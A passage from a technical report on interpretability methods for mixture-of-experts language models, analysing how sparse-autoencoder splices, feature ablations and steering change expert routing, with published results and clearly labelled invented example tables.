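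This argument is strongest if routers respond to meaning and the choice of expert affects predictions. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, found both in small models with 1,024 experts per layer. The word "bank" activated largely different experts in a sentence about a river and in one about a central bank, with a Jaccard similarity of only 0.14 at the first routing step. Blocking a single random expert changed nothing, but blocking one associated with time words lowered the probability of such words by 33.7% on relevant prompts, and blocking one associated with places lowered that of place words by 23.2%.

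Blocking an expert for numbers and another for discourse connectives also had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. Each expert in these models has only one input direction and one output direction, so the experts of a large model may be less specialised.

### Why near-tie flips might not count

When two experts are nearly tied, the router's choice between them may be close to arbitrary. A free-routing score then penalises the autoencoder for failing to reproduce a choice it doesn't need to explain.

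*MoE Pretraining* (Xin, 2026) shows that adding numbers in a different order can reverse such a choice. Xin trained models of 25 to 117 million parameters several times with the same seed and data, changing only how the processors shared the work, which alters the order of addition. After 8 of 1,221 training steps, a flipped choice had a smaller routing margin than an unchanged one in 97% to 100% of comparisons. An autoencoder that preserves a choice this easily reversed has explained hardly anything more about the model than one that flips it.

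In the main comparison, over 90% of routing decisions differed by the end of training, but validation losses stayed within the range that new random seeds produced. This is weaker evidence for interchangeable experts than it seems, because each run trained its own experts along with its routers, so experts with the same number in different runs may not have the same function. A splice instead sends tokens to different experts in a finished model, and those experts have had no chance to adapt.

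The problem grows with the number of experts. Xin kept the total and active size fixed and found that near ties made up 2.7% of routing decisions early in training with 8 experts and 23.3% with 64. An autoencoder with the same reconstruction error could therefore cause more flips in a model with many small experts.

Weak preferences are common in larger models too. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro, 2026) describes a billion-parameter model that runs 2 of 27 experts per token. On average, the 25 unselected experts together hold 66.1% of the router's probability. But this wide spread does not show that the experts are equally useful. Running eight experts per token instead of two raised the model's loss by 0.58.

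### How much the lowest-ranked expert matters

A near-tie flip replaces an expert at the bottom of the selected set, so its harm depends on how much that expert contributes. *SAE Interprets MoE* reports that gate weights in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B fall slowly with rank, from 0.231 for the top expert through 0.169 and 0.137 to 0.074 for the eighth. The experts' contributions to an active autoencoder feature fall much faster. On average, the largest contributor supplies 0.512 of what the experts add to the feature, and the smallest supplies 0.005.

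An expert's contribution to a feature is its gate weight multiplied by how well its output matches the feature's encoder direction. The paper divides each contribution by the total for all eight experts, then ranks the experts by their shares separately for every token and feature. The half a per cent figure is therefore for the expert with the eighth-largest contribution, which may not be the one with the eighth-largest gate weight.

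Ranking experts by their contribution to a feature can give different averages from ranking them by gate weight, as an invented example with three experts shows. Experts A, B and C have gate weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Their outputs match one feature with strengths of 1, 0 and 8, so after weighting they supply 24%, 0% and 76% of it. They match a second feature with strengths of 6, 1 and 0, so they supply 91%, 9% and 0% of that one. The smallest contribution is 0% for both features, so the lowest contribution rank averages 0%, while expert C, which has the lowest gate weight, averages 38%.

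The smallest contributions are also low because the paper counts negative ones as zero, which at layer 30 affects an average of 1.29 of the eight experts. An expert that strongly suppresses a feature therefore ranks at the bottom, even though replacing it could change the feature a great deal.

The gate weight is a better guide to the effect of a flip at the cutoff, because the expert that drops out at a near tie has the lowest router logit of those selected. Suppose the experts' outputs are orthogonal and equally long, and the fourth to seventh experts share the remaining gate weight evenly. Replacing the eighth expert with an unrelated one at the same weight of 0.074 would move the layer's output by about 28% of its length, and the cosine similarity between the old and new outputs would be 0.96.

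That calculation matters for a result in the hardware paper *HDA-MoE* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which replaced selected experts with others from just below the cutoff. When the replaced expert was one of the lower-ranked ones, the layer's old and new outputs kept a high cosine similarity, and the paper suggests that some experts may be interchangeable. However, a low gate weight produces a high cosine similarity even if the two experts have nothing in common. The result shows that such a swap changes the direction of the layer's output only a little, but it doesn't show that the two experts compute the same thing.

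Athmaram and colleagues tested how gate weight affects predictions by forcing an expert associated with religion into the selected sets of Qwen3-30B-A3B and measuring the probability of religious words on 60 neutral prompts. At a weight of 0.42, which they give as typical for a naturally top-ranked expert, these words were 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the ratio was 0.95. A random expert did not raise the probability above its normal level at any weight they tried. The effect therefore depended on both which expert was forced in and how much weight it had.

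These are the weights before renormalisation. Afterwards they were 0.55 and 0.27, so the effect disappeared at a weight well above the 0.074 of an average eighth-ranked expert. This supports the case against counting near-tie flips, but not conclusively. At the lower weight, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.49 to 1.81, so the test could have missed anything from a halving to an 81% increase. The test also measured only words about religion, and an expert that has no effect on those words may still affect other predictions. Even the result at the higher weight is uncertain, because the increase was not statistically significant on a second list of religious words.

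He and colleagues offer some evidence that the router's choices are not arbitrary. If they were, adding noise to the routing should scatter the model's predictions around the original ones. In their experiments, the predictions for the first token did spread out, but their centre also moved steadily away from the original as the noise increased. Strong noise also replaces experts that had a clear lead, so this result doesn't establish whether the choice between nearly tied experts is arbitrary.

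### Whether other experts would have predicted as well

The most direct evidence comes from Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*. They took Qwen3-30B-A3B's correct solutions to hard mathematics problems and changed the experts at one layer for one token at a time. For each token, they drew 32 alternative sets from the 32 highest-scoring experts, favouring those with higher scores. They then recomputed the gate weights and measured the probability of the solution's next token. Table 11 groups the tokens by the average of this probability across the alternative sets.

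| | Confident (above 0.9) | Ambiguous (0.5 to 0.9) | Fragile (0.5 or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Probability with the original experts | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best experts tried | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Original experts were the best of the 33 sets | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

*Table 11. Published measurements from a related setting: alternative experts at the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with no autoencoder. From Yoon and colleagues.*

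The choice among these experts hardly mattered on nearly four fifths of the tokens, but it mattered a great deal on the rest. Raising a token's probability from 40.2% to 60.6% lowers its loss by 0.41, whereas raising it from 99.6% to 99.8% lowers the loss by only 0.002. Most of the loss increases and accidental decreases caused by a splice's flips should therefore occur on tokens that are hard for the model to predict.

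The gap of 20.4 points on fragile tokens exaggerates how bad the original choice was, because the best of 33 varying results is always above their average. The probability under the original experts closely tracked the average over the alternatives, so the original choice was typical. This supports the view that many choices are arbitrary in their effect on the average prediction, although individual predictions still changed considerably.

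The pattern also appeared at other layers, though the gap on fragile tokens was only 11.4 points at the first layer. It also appeared in gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE-1B-7B, with last-layer gaps of 11.8 to 24.9 points. However, the alternatives could replace several experts at once, including some with a clear lead, so these figures do not measure the effect of a single near-tie flip.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the poor choices to training. The language-modelling loss evaluates only the experts that ran, so the router gets no information about whether others would have predicted the token better. When they retrained only the last layer's router on such comparisons, Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b solved slightly more competition problems for most numbers of attempts. A flip can therefore improve a prediction, but it still departs from the original model, and a faithfulness test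 measures agreement with that model, including its poor choices.

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) claim more broadly, in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, that routing matters little. They trained models of 76 to 84 million parameters with five routing layouts, which differed, for instance, in whether a token passed through the experts once or several times. All five reached perplexities between 33.93 and 34.72. Perplexity was 35.03 with routing by fixed random directions and 36.04 when a fixed rule assigned tokens to experts by position. The corresponding losses are only 0.03 and 0.06 above that of the best of the five.

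In each of these models, though, the experts trained under the routing they would later use. In the finished Gemma model described in the background section, choosing experts at random raised the loss by about 3.2. A model can learn to work well with almost any routing and still depend heavily on the one it learned, so the result on layouts is no reason to ignore flips.

### Sorting flips by margin and damage

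A practical compromise is to separate near-tie flips from the rest and measure how much damage each group does, because the evidence doesn't justify either counting every flip as lost information or ignoring flips altogether.

1. In the clean run, compute the routing margin for every token and layer, and divide it by the standard deviation of that token's router logits so that layers are comparable. Choose a threshold for near ties before looking at the losses. Xin uses a scaled margin of 0.01, and it is worth repeating the analysis with a few other values.
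2. Run the model on the reconstruction, replaying the clean selected sets only where the clean margin was small. The routers choose freely everywhere else.
3. Do the reverse, replaying the clean sets only where the margin was wide.
4. Compare both losses with those of the free and frozen runs.

The clean margins alone determine which decisions to replay, so the grouping does not depend on what the splice does. Table 12 applies the procedure to two invented autoencoders.

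| Run on the reconstruction | Autoencoder P | Autoencoder Q |
|---|---|---|
| Free routing | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| Clean sets replayed at near ties only | 2.61 | 2.68 |
| Clean sets replayed at wide margins only | 2.68 | 2.61 |
| Frozen routing | 2.58 | 2.58 |

*Table 12. Invented numbers. Spliced-in losses when different groups of routing decisions are frozen.*

P and Q have the same free and frozen losses, so we can't distinguish them from those two runs alone. For P, freezing the near ties removes 0.09 of the 0.12 that routing adds to the loss, or 0.10 if the wide-margin decisions are already frozen. For Q, it removes only 0.02 or 0.03. Tiny errors trigger most of P's damage, which suggests that the metric is fragile. Q's damage suggests that information was lost, and it should count against the autoencoder.

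The reason lies in the earlier half-margin bound, which *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) also derives. A flip at a wide margin therefore requires at least one logit to move a long way, so the router's input must have changed substantially. At a near tie, almost any error in the wrong direction is enough. (The bound applies to top-k selection only. Some software limits how many tokens an expert can accept, which can change the experts that run even when the top k stay the same.)

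The size of the loss change matters as well as the margin. If Q had many wide-margin flips but freezing them hardly changed the loss, the reconstruction would have altered something the routers depend on but that matters little for predicting this text. The flip rate should then appear in the results, without a claim that the flips caused the loss increase.

A public ranking should use the free loss as its main figure, because it describes the model people get when they use the autoencoder. The frozen loss should appear next to it. If the two losses rank a pair of autoencoders differently, sorting the flips shows whether the reversal matters much. An autoencoder that leads on frozen loss but falls behind on free loss only because of near-tie flips has probably not captured less of the model than its rival.

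The rule can mislead when a wide-margin flip at a later layer results from an earlier near-tie flip and not from the autoencoder's error itself. Replaying the clean sets at near ties prevents the initial flip, so any wide-margin flips that remain must have another cause. A large error can also cause wide-margin flips whatever its direction, so only the random-error control can show whether the autoencoder's errors are unusually harmful to routing.

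An evaluator also cannot measure the damage of each flip separately and add up the results. Xu and colleagues measured the effects of replacing single experts and used the sums of those effects to pick the five most influential of 32 combinations for each question. This method identified only 69.2% of the true top five in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 76.7% in Gemma-4-26B-A4B, even though each measurement already included the later routing changes caused by the replacement. The rule avoids part of this problem by freezing whole groups of decisions at once, but the two groups can still interact.

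The hardest cases are near-tie flips that do real harm. If the choices at near ties were arbitrary, flips would help about as often as they hurt, and the average loss would barely change, though the KL divergence would still rise. A consistent increase in loss, like P's 0.09, suggests that the original experts suited those tokens better. Flips can also do more harm when k is smaller. With renormalised gate weights and no balancing bias, the lowest-ranked expert can have a weight of up to 1/k, which is 0.125 when eight experts run and 0.5 when two run.

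A small margin can also reflect a meaningful decision. Suppose a sentence barely indicates whether "bank" means a river bank or a financial one, and one weak feature leads the router to choose the expert for finance. An autoencoder that drops this feature causes a near-tie flip by losing the information that decided the choice. If the autoencoder's near-tie flips replace particular experts with particular others much more often than flips caused by random errors of the same length do, it may be dropping such a feature. The evaluator should then look for the missing feature before attributing the flips to the metric.

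## Feature ablation and steering when routing can change

Ablating or steering a single feature changes an activation much less than a full splice does. Ablation removes the feature, steering adds more of it, and the evaluator attributes the resulting change in the model's output to that feature. If the edit also makes the router swap one expert for another, the swap can affect the output more than everything else the feature does, because the jump it causes does not shrink with the size of the edit.

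### When an ablation crosses a routing boundary

Suppose that at one token the lowest-ranked selected expert leads the best unselected expert by 0.10 in router logits. A feature with direction $d$ and activation $a$ supports the selected expert, and each unit of its activation contributes 0.04 to the lead. Ablating the feature subtracts $a\,d$ from the router's input, so the gap becomes

$$0.10 - 0.04\,a,$$

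which reaches zero at $a = 2.5$. Suppose also that the ablation raises the token's loss by 0.002 per unit of activation while the experts stay the same, and that swapping the two experts adds 0.030. All these numbers are invented.

| Activation removed | Gap after ablation | Selected set | Loss increase, free routing | Loss increase, frozen routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.060 | same | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
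| 2.0 | 0.020 | same | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| 2.4 | 0.004 | same | 0.0048 | 0.0048 |
| 2.6 | −0.004 | changed | 0.0352 | 0.0052 |
| 4.0 | −0.060 | changed | 0.0380 | 0.0080 |

*Table 13. Invented numbers. Effect of ablating one feature at one token, by the feature's activation.*

Between activations of 2.4 and 2.6, the feature becomes 8% stronger and its measured effect becomes seven times as large. The measurement at 2.6 is correct, since removing the feature does raise the loss by 0.0352, but it does not show that the feature matters seven times as much at 2.6 as at 2.4. The threshold also depends on the rest of the activation vector. At a token where the gap starts at 0.20, the same feature would need an activation above 5.0 for its removal to change the routing.

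Routing changes can reverse the ranking of features by how much their removal raises the loss. If removing a second feature always raises the loss by 0.010 and doesn't affect the router, that feature ranks above the first when the first feature's activation is 2.4 and far below it when the activation is 2.6. With frozen routing, the second feature ranks higher at both activations.

Averaging over tokens hides the jump but still includes it. If the first feature has an activation of 2 at 90 tokens and 3 at another ten, and the gap is always 0.10, the average loss increase is 0.0072. No token has an effect near that value, because the increase is 0.004 at 90 of them and 0.036 at the other ten. Flips occur at a tenth of the tokens but account for 42% of the average. They also widen the difference between the two groups from 0.002 to 0.032, which makes the standard deviation 16 times as large.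 If the tokens are independent, the evaluator needs 256 times as many to estimate the average as precisely as without flips.

Ranking thousands of features on a small sample will therefore tend to put features at the top that happened to cause a few harmful flips. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses a selection procedure that would help. The paper looks for experts whose contribution rescues a factual answer in a corrupted run. It considers only experts that recur in a minimum number of discovery prompts, picks the one with the highest average rescue, then tests it on separate validation prompts against randomly chosen experts active at the same layer. The equivalent for features is to select them on one set of texts, then compare them on another set with random features active at the same tokens.

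The effects of removing features separately also do not add up to the effect of removing them together. If two features each contribute 0.06 to the gap of 0.10, removing either one leaves the experts unchanged, but removing both swaps them. If each contributes 0.12, removing either one causes the swap, so adding the two separate results counts the swap's effect twice.

Lasy and colleagues found that many features encode routing information redundantly, so ablating a group of features may cause routing flips much more often than ablating one. Removing a single feature may rarely displace an expert with a clear lead, but removing several dozen could.

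### What gradient-based attribution misses

Running a separate ablation for each of tens of thousands of features is expensive, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, describe the simplest version, called attribution patching. If $L$ is the loss and $a$ is a feature's activation, the estimated effect of setting the feature to zero is

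$$L(0) - L(a) \;\approx\; -a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}.$$

A single backward pass gives this estimate for every feature. In the example, the derivative is −0.002, so the estimate is 0.002 times the activation. The estimate is exact for activations up to 2.5. At an activation of 2.6, the estimate is 0.0052, but the true effect is 0.0352.

The gradient does not reflect the jump in output that can occur when the selected experts change. With renormalised gate weights, the derivative with respect to an unselected expert's score is zero, however close that expert is to the cutoff. In a model that takes the softmax over all experts and does not renormalise, the unselected scores enter the denominator, but the gradient still does not depend on what those experts would compute.

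Integrated gradients, which Marks and colleagues use for greater accuracy, average the gradient over ten points between the original value and the replacement. In the example, all ten gradients are −0.002 and the estimate is still 0.0052. If the newly selected expert responded differently to the feature, the average would reflect the change in slope but still leave out the jump. Taking more points does not help. Under free routing, *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* found that the gap between the attributions and the true change settled at a stable floor on several mixture-of-experts architectures.

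*Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* describes a backward pass for training that treats the top-k selection as if it passed every gate weight through unchanged, so that gradients reach all the experts. If used for attribution, this would at best estimate the effect of mixing in a little of an unselected expert's output. A routing flip is a different change because it replaces one expert with another at full weight.

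Marks and colleagues compared their gradient estimates with the effects of real interventions. The estimates were accurate for most features, but attribution patching underestimated effects in the first feed-forward layer and the early residual stream. Their model, Pythia-70M, is dense, so that result does not cover jumps caused by routing changes. In a mixture-of-experts model, the evaluator has to repeat the comparison on a sample of features and include tokens with small routing margins.

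Gradients can still help to find the tokens where the estimate is likely to fail. For a single feature, Lasy and colleagues use the gradient of the gap $m_i$ from "Counting the flips that a splice causes":

$$c_{if} = a_f\; d_f \cdot \nabla m_i.$$

Ablating the feature reduces expert $i$'s gap by about $c_{if}$. In the example, the estimated reduction at an activation of 2.6 is 0.04 × 2.6 = 0.104, which exceeds the gap of 0.10 and correctly predicts the flip. An evaluator can therefore use the gradient of the loss for most tokens and run real ablations for those where $c_{if}$ is close to the gap or larger.

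Lasy and colleagues note that this estimate ignores the possibility that another expert becomes the closest rival. Suppose the closest rival is 0.10 behind the selected expert and gains 0.01 per unit of activation removed, while a second rival is 0.14 behind and gains 0.07. The estimate predicts a flip at an activation of 10, but the second rival displaces the selected expert at 2. When only normalisation lies between the edit and the next router, it is safer to subtract the feature, recompute all of that router's logits and compare the selected sets. This takes one small matrix multiplication per token and makes no approximation.

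Comparing the feature's direction with the expert's row in the router matrix by cosine similarity takes less computation. When Lasy and colleagues used this method to pick a small set of features for each expert, those features predicted expert selection less well than features picked using $c_{if}$ at all five layers tested. Cosine similarity doesn't account for how active a feature is or which other expert is competing for selection. The comparison measured only prediction, so it doesn't show how often either method identifies a feature whose removal changes which expert is selected.

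### Adding the reconstruction error back

The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a poor baseline for the ablated reconstruction $\hat{x} - a\,d$, which is decoded from the same sparse code without the feature. The autoencoder's error has already moved the router logits in both runs, so the comparison tests the feature against a gap between logits that the original model didn't have.

Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating the reconstruction error $e$ as part of the model's computation, alongside the features. To ablate a feature, one removes its term from the reconstruction and adds $e$ back. This is the same as subtracting the feature from the original activation:

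$$(\hat{x} - a\,d) + e \;=\; x - a\,d.$$

With no feature removed, the model receives $x$ itself, so the baseline is the clean run. Table 14 compares the two baselines, using the same slope of 0.002 and jump of 0.030 as before.

| Baseline | Gap before ablation | Loss increase, activation 2 | Loss increase, activation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Reconstruction whose error closes the gap by 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.034 | 0.036 |
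| Reconstruction whose error closes the gap by 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.004 | 0.006 |

*Table 14. Invented numbers. The measured effect of the same feature against three baselines.*

In the second row, the reconstruction error has closed most of the gap, so ablating the feature at an activation of 2 causes a flip that it would not cause in the original model. In the third row, the error has already swapped the experts, so the ablation cannot swap them again. Ablating the feature at an activation of 3 therefore appears to have almost no effect on the loss, although removing it from the original activation would raise the loss by 0.036. Reconstruction error can thus overstate or understate a feature's effect, and one autoencoder can do both at different tokens.

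Comparing the clean run with a reconstruction that lacks the feature is even worse, because it attributes the damage from the whole reconstruction error to that one feature. Even in Pythia-70M, which has no routers, Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual stream error terms from their circuits severely disrupted the model, although these errors made up only 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

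Keeping the error prevents every flip that the error would have caused, so the baseline run has none, but removing a feature can still cause flips. In the first row of Table 14, removing an activation of 3 closes the gap by 0.12 and swaps the experts. To measure the feature's effect without the swap, the evaluator also has to replay the expert sets selected in the clean run, which reduces the loss increase from 0.036 to 0.006.

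Choosing between the two figures is the same as choosing between total and direct effects for a whole reconstruction, but the case for counting the flip is stronger here. If a feature marks French text and the router uses it to select an expert that handles French, the flip is part of what the feature does. Researchers have to say which figure they report in either case. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, for example, suppresses an expert's contribution without choosing a replacement or renormalising the other gate weights, and states that its results are therefore conditional on fixed routing.

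Keeping the error can also leave part of a feature in place after ablation. Suppose the true strength of a feature at some token is 3.0, but the encoder gives it an activation of 2.0. The missing 1.0 ends up in the error, so the ablation doesn't remove it. The gap closes by 0.08 instead of 0.12, and the evaluator misses a routing flip that removing the whole feature would have caused. So when the autoencoder reconstructs a token badly, a small effect with the error kept is weaker evidence that the feature is unimportant.

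If autoencoders are in place at several layers, ablating a feature in one changes the activations that later ones receive. Recomputing each later reconstruction error from the current activation keeps the later splices exact, so the ablation is the only intervention. Reusing the errors from the clean run would combine new features with old errors, which adds another disturbance and can cause routing flips.

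Marks and colleagues also use the features and error terms to find circuits, small sets that together produce a behaviour. To test a circuit, they replace every feature outside it with its average value. In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement. The same test on a mixture-of-experts model would greatly change the input to every later router. A low score could mean that the circuit lacks a feature the behaviour needs, or that replacing the other features made the routers select different experts. Repeating the test with the experts fixed to those selected in the clean run would help distinguish these explanations.

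They also suggest that the share of an effect that falls on the error terms could measure an autoencoder's quality, since better autoencoders tended to have a smaller share. If the share is computed from gradients, it leaves out the jumps that occur when the error flips the routing. In a mixture-of-experts model, this omission could make an autoencoder look better than it is.

### Dose-response curves in steering

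A steering test usually reports how the output changes as the strength $\alpha$ increases. At a single token, a change in which experts the router selects would appear as a step in this curve. Averaging over many tokens hides these steps, because different tokens change experts at different strengths. A steadily rising average therefore doesn't show that the feature acts in proportion to its strength.

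In an invented example, routing margins are spread evenly between 0 and 0.40, and steering reduces each margin by 0.04 per unit of strength. The share of tokens whose routing has flipped at strength $\alpha$ is then $\alpha/10$, up to a strength of 10. Steering raises the log-probability of a target word by 0.02 per unit while the experts stay the same, and a flip adds another 0.10.

| Strength | Tokens with a flip | Rise in log-probability, free routing | Rise in log-probability, frozen routing |
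|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 25% | 0.075 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.30 |

*Table 15. Invented numbers. A steering curve that averages over tokens with different routing margins.*

Up to a steering strength of 10, the free-routing curve is a straight line with a slope of 0.03. A third of that slope comes from routing flips, but the line's shape doesn't reveal this. Above 10, no tokens are left to flip and the slope falls to 0.02, which a reader would probably attribute to ordinary saturation.

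Routing alone can produce a strong dose-response curve. In their small models, Ternovtsii and Bilak pushed the vector that determines routing towards the region of one chosen expert. Steering towards an expert for time words raised the probability of such words by a median of 321% over 44 varied prompts, with a positive effect on 98% of them. At the strongest setting mentioned, the probability rose from 0.17 to 0.49, and the models' loss fell by 15% instead of rising. The effect varied by category. On prompts suited to each category, the gain was 191% for time words but only 7% for discourse connectives. These effect sizes may not hold in larger models, but a steady response to $\alpha$ does not prove that a feature works by adding content to the residual stream.

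Three checks help separate the two explanations. The easiest is to record the flip rate in each layer at every steering strength, alongside the steering result. At a strength of zero, the flip rate should match the noise floor. If the output changes substantially before the flip rate rises, routing changes cannot explain that part of the effect.

The next check repeats the curve with frozen routing. This is simple when the model reads a fixed text and the evaluator measures the probability of certain words. It is harder when the model generates text, because once the steered text diverges from the original, there are no clean routes for the later tokens. One solution is to run the unmodified model on the text generated so far, record which experts it selects, and replay those selections in the steered run to generate the next token. This roughly doubles the computation.

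The remaining check is to steer with random directions of the same length as $\alpha d$, drawing several for each strength. If, at a strength of 5, the feature flips the routing of 50% of tokens and random directions flip 10%, the feature's direction favours particular experts. The expert changes may then be part of how the feature works. If both flip 50% but only the feature raises the target word's probability, the flips alone don't explain that increase, though they may explain a loss of fluency seen with both. A random direction mostly lies outside the router row space, so directions from other features of the same autoencoder are a stricter control.

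Very high strengths can make the routing nearly the same for every token. If steering acts on the residual stream $x$ and the router normalises its input, then as $\alpha$ grows,

$$\Gamma\,\frac{x + \alpha d}{\mathrm{rms}(x + \alpha d)} \;\longrightarrow\; \Gamma\,\frac{d}{\mathrm{rms}(d)}.$$

The limit does not depend on $x$, so at the first router after the edit, if no attention step lies in between, every token eventually goes to the same $k$ experts regardless of its meaning. Counting the different experts used across a passage reveals this before the text becomes obviously repetitive or incoherent.

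*Qwen-Scope* provides public autoencoders that can be used for these tests, covering every layer of two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base. In one of its steering examples, suppressing a feature for Chinese stops a Qwen3 model from mixing Chinese into an English answer. In a mixture-of-experts model, a result like this could come directly from suppressing the feature, from the router switching away from experts that favour Chinese, or from both.

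### Steering without changing the router logits

Instead of measuring the flips afterwards, one can try to design an edit that doesn't cause any. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, do this in two steps. They first remove the part of the steering vector that lies in the router row space of the layer they edit, so that this layer's router logits stay the same. Later layers can turn what is left into a change that their own routers respond to. At a chosen set of protected layers, the method therefore takes the router's input from a clean run, $h^0$, and the current input, $h'$, and replaces the current input with

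$$\tilde{h} = h^0 + (I - P)(h' - h^0),$$

where $P$ is the projection onto that layer's router row space. The router then produces exactly its clean logits.

Frozen routing replays the selected expert sets, which overrides the router's choice but leaves the edit intact. Projection also restores the gate weights, but it changes the edit. The experts receive the same vector as the router, so projection removes the same part of the edit from both. If a feature acts mainly by selecting an expert, projection removes most of its effect and makes it look inert. Anyone who applies projection to a feature should report what share of the direction's length remains.

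Zhang and colleagues tested the method on six models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b. For truthfulness, they built steering vectors from 200 TruthfulQA questions and measured how often the model preferred the true answer on another 200. For fact editing, they used 200 records from CounterFact, a collection of false replacement facts. Success means the model prefers the new answer to the original, and preservation means it still prefers the original answer for a neighbouring fact. They compared five ways of building the vector, all with the same routing protection. RepE is an existing steering method that does not protect the routing.

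| Method | TruthfulQA accuracy | Edit success | Neighbouring facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 41.0% | 16.8% | 85.0% |
| RepE | 42.2% | 28.8% | 68.8% |
| Protected: difference of means | 46.5% | 80.4% | 13.8% |
| Protected: normal of a linear classifier | 51.5% | 87.3% | 24.9% |
| Protected: difference of means in a few main directions | 43.8% | 72.9% | 10.8% |
| Protected: difference of means, adjusted for variation within each group | 55.8% | 94.8% | 39.5% |
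| Protected: difference of means, adjusted for how the groups' variation differs | 58.6% | 96.3% | 22.9% |

*Table 16. Published measurements from a related setting: steering vectors built from contrasting examples, not autoencoder features. Averages over six models, from Zhang and colleagues.*

The best vector raised TruthfulQA accuracy in all six models, by 12.5 to 23.5 points. With 200 questions, a single score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so gains that large are unlikely to be due to chance. Edit success rose even more, but the share of neighbouring facts that the model preserved fell from 85.0% to 22.9%. Keeping the routing stable evidently does not keep an edit local, perhaps because the vector makes the new answer more likely in general, whichever experts run.

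These results do not show how much the routing protection contributed, because the unmodified model has neither steering nor protection, and RepE differs in both the vector and the protection. The differences among the five protected versions do show how much the vector matters. With the same protection, the plain difference of means gained 5.5 points on TruthfulQA, and the best vector gained another 12.1.

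The paper's appendix compares the best vector with and without the protection, but only on a third task, and that comparison removes the projection and the later corrections together. No experiment tests the projection alone. Zhang and colleagues also report that preserving clean routes restored much of the effect of several existing steering methods in one model. To isolate the projection's effect on truthfulness or fact editing, one would need to run the same vector with neither step, each step alone, and both, tuning the strength separately each time. Removing the same number of random directions would be a useful further control.

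It is also uncertain how far the results apply to autoencoder features. The vectors come from differences between two groups of examples, and the method adds them at many layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it edits 30 of the 48 layers and protects 37. Steering a single feature at one layer disturbs the model far less, so flips may affect the result less and protection may help less.

Changing a model's weights can disturb its routing too. *MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) inserts new facts by adjusting the experts' output matrices, which can change which experts later layers select. To limit this drift, the method collects the vectors that each expert multiplies by its output matrix on prompts whose answers should stay the same. It then restricts every weight update to directions that those vectors hardly use. The experts' outputs on these prompts barely change, so the later routers receive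 almost the same inputs. The paper measures any remaining routing drift by the Jaccard similarity between the sets of experts selected before and after the edit, or by the KL divergence between the router probabilities.

The projection in *RARE* depends on the router's matrix, so it works for any text at the protected layers, while the one in *MoEEdit* depends on a sample of prompts and offers no guarantee for text unlike that sample. Gu and colleagues analyse the drift using a gradient-based approximation of the softmax over all experts, leaving out the top-k selection. Their analysis can therefore predict gradual changes in router probabilities but not the jump when one expert replaces another. Gradient-based attribution has the same limitation. Their projection does not depend on this approximation, because a router whose input stays the same selects the same experts.

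## Choosing where to place the autoencoder and how to train it

Researchers who have not yet trained an autoencoder can choose a placement and training objective that limit routing flips. The placement determines which routers receive the autoencoder's error, and the objective influences how strongly that error affects them.

### Which routers each location affects

A typical mixture-of-experts layer adds the output of attention to the residual stream, normalises the result and passes it to the router and the experts. It then adds the weighted sum of the experts' outputs to the stream. A splice can change a router's selected set only if it comes before that router. The last row of Table 17 is a *transcoder*, which predicts the output of one part of a model from that part's input. This one predicts the experts' outputs from the vector they receive.

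| Location of the splice | Router of the same layer | Routers of later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, before or after attention | can change | can change |
| Input to the mixture-of-experts layer | can change | can change |
| The same input, replaced only for the experts | protected | can change |
| Summed output of the experts | protected | can change |
| Separate outputs of the experts | protected | can change |
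| Transcoder, with the router still on the original input | protected | can change |

*Table 17. Derived from the order of computation, not measured. Routers whose selected sets a splice can change.*

Splicing the autoencoder's reconstruction into the residual stream replaces everything that later layers receive. Splicing it in at the input to the mixture-of-experts layer instead sends it only to the router and the experts, and the original stream bypasses them. Later routers are affected only through the change in this layer's output. This location also gives the cleanest test of a single router, because the router's input changes by exactly the reconstruction error.

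Giving the reconstruction to the experts but not to the router leaves that layer's selected experts and gate weights unchanged. If a second run also gives the reconstruction to the router, the difference in loss between the two runs measures the router's whole influence at that layer, including smooth changes in the gate weights.

A splice on the experts' summed output comes too late to affect their own router. If $u$ is the residual stream after attention and $y$ is the layer's output, the next layer receives

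$$u + \hat{y} = (u + y) - e$$

instead of $u + y$, so the error $e$ is still in the stream when the next router scores its experts. If that router's nearest boundary is 0.08 away, as in an earlier invented example, an error with a component of 0.10 towards it swaps two experts, leaving aside attention and normalisation.

Placing the autoencoder after a layer's router instead of before it helps more in later layers, because it protects only that one router. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a splice on the residual stream just before layer 4 can affect 45 of the 48 routers, and one on layer 4's expert output can affect 44. At layer 46, the numbers are three and two. In the last layer, a splice after the router can't cause any routing flips.

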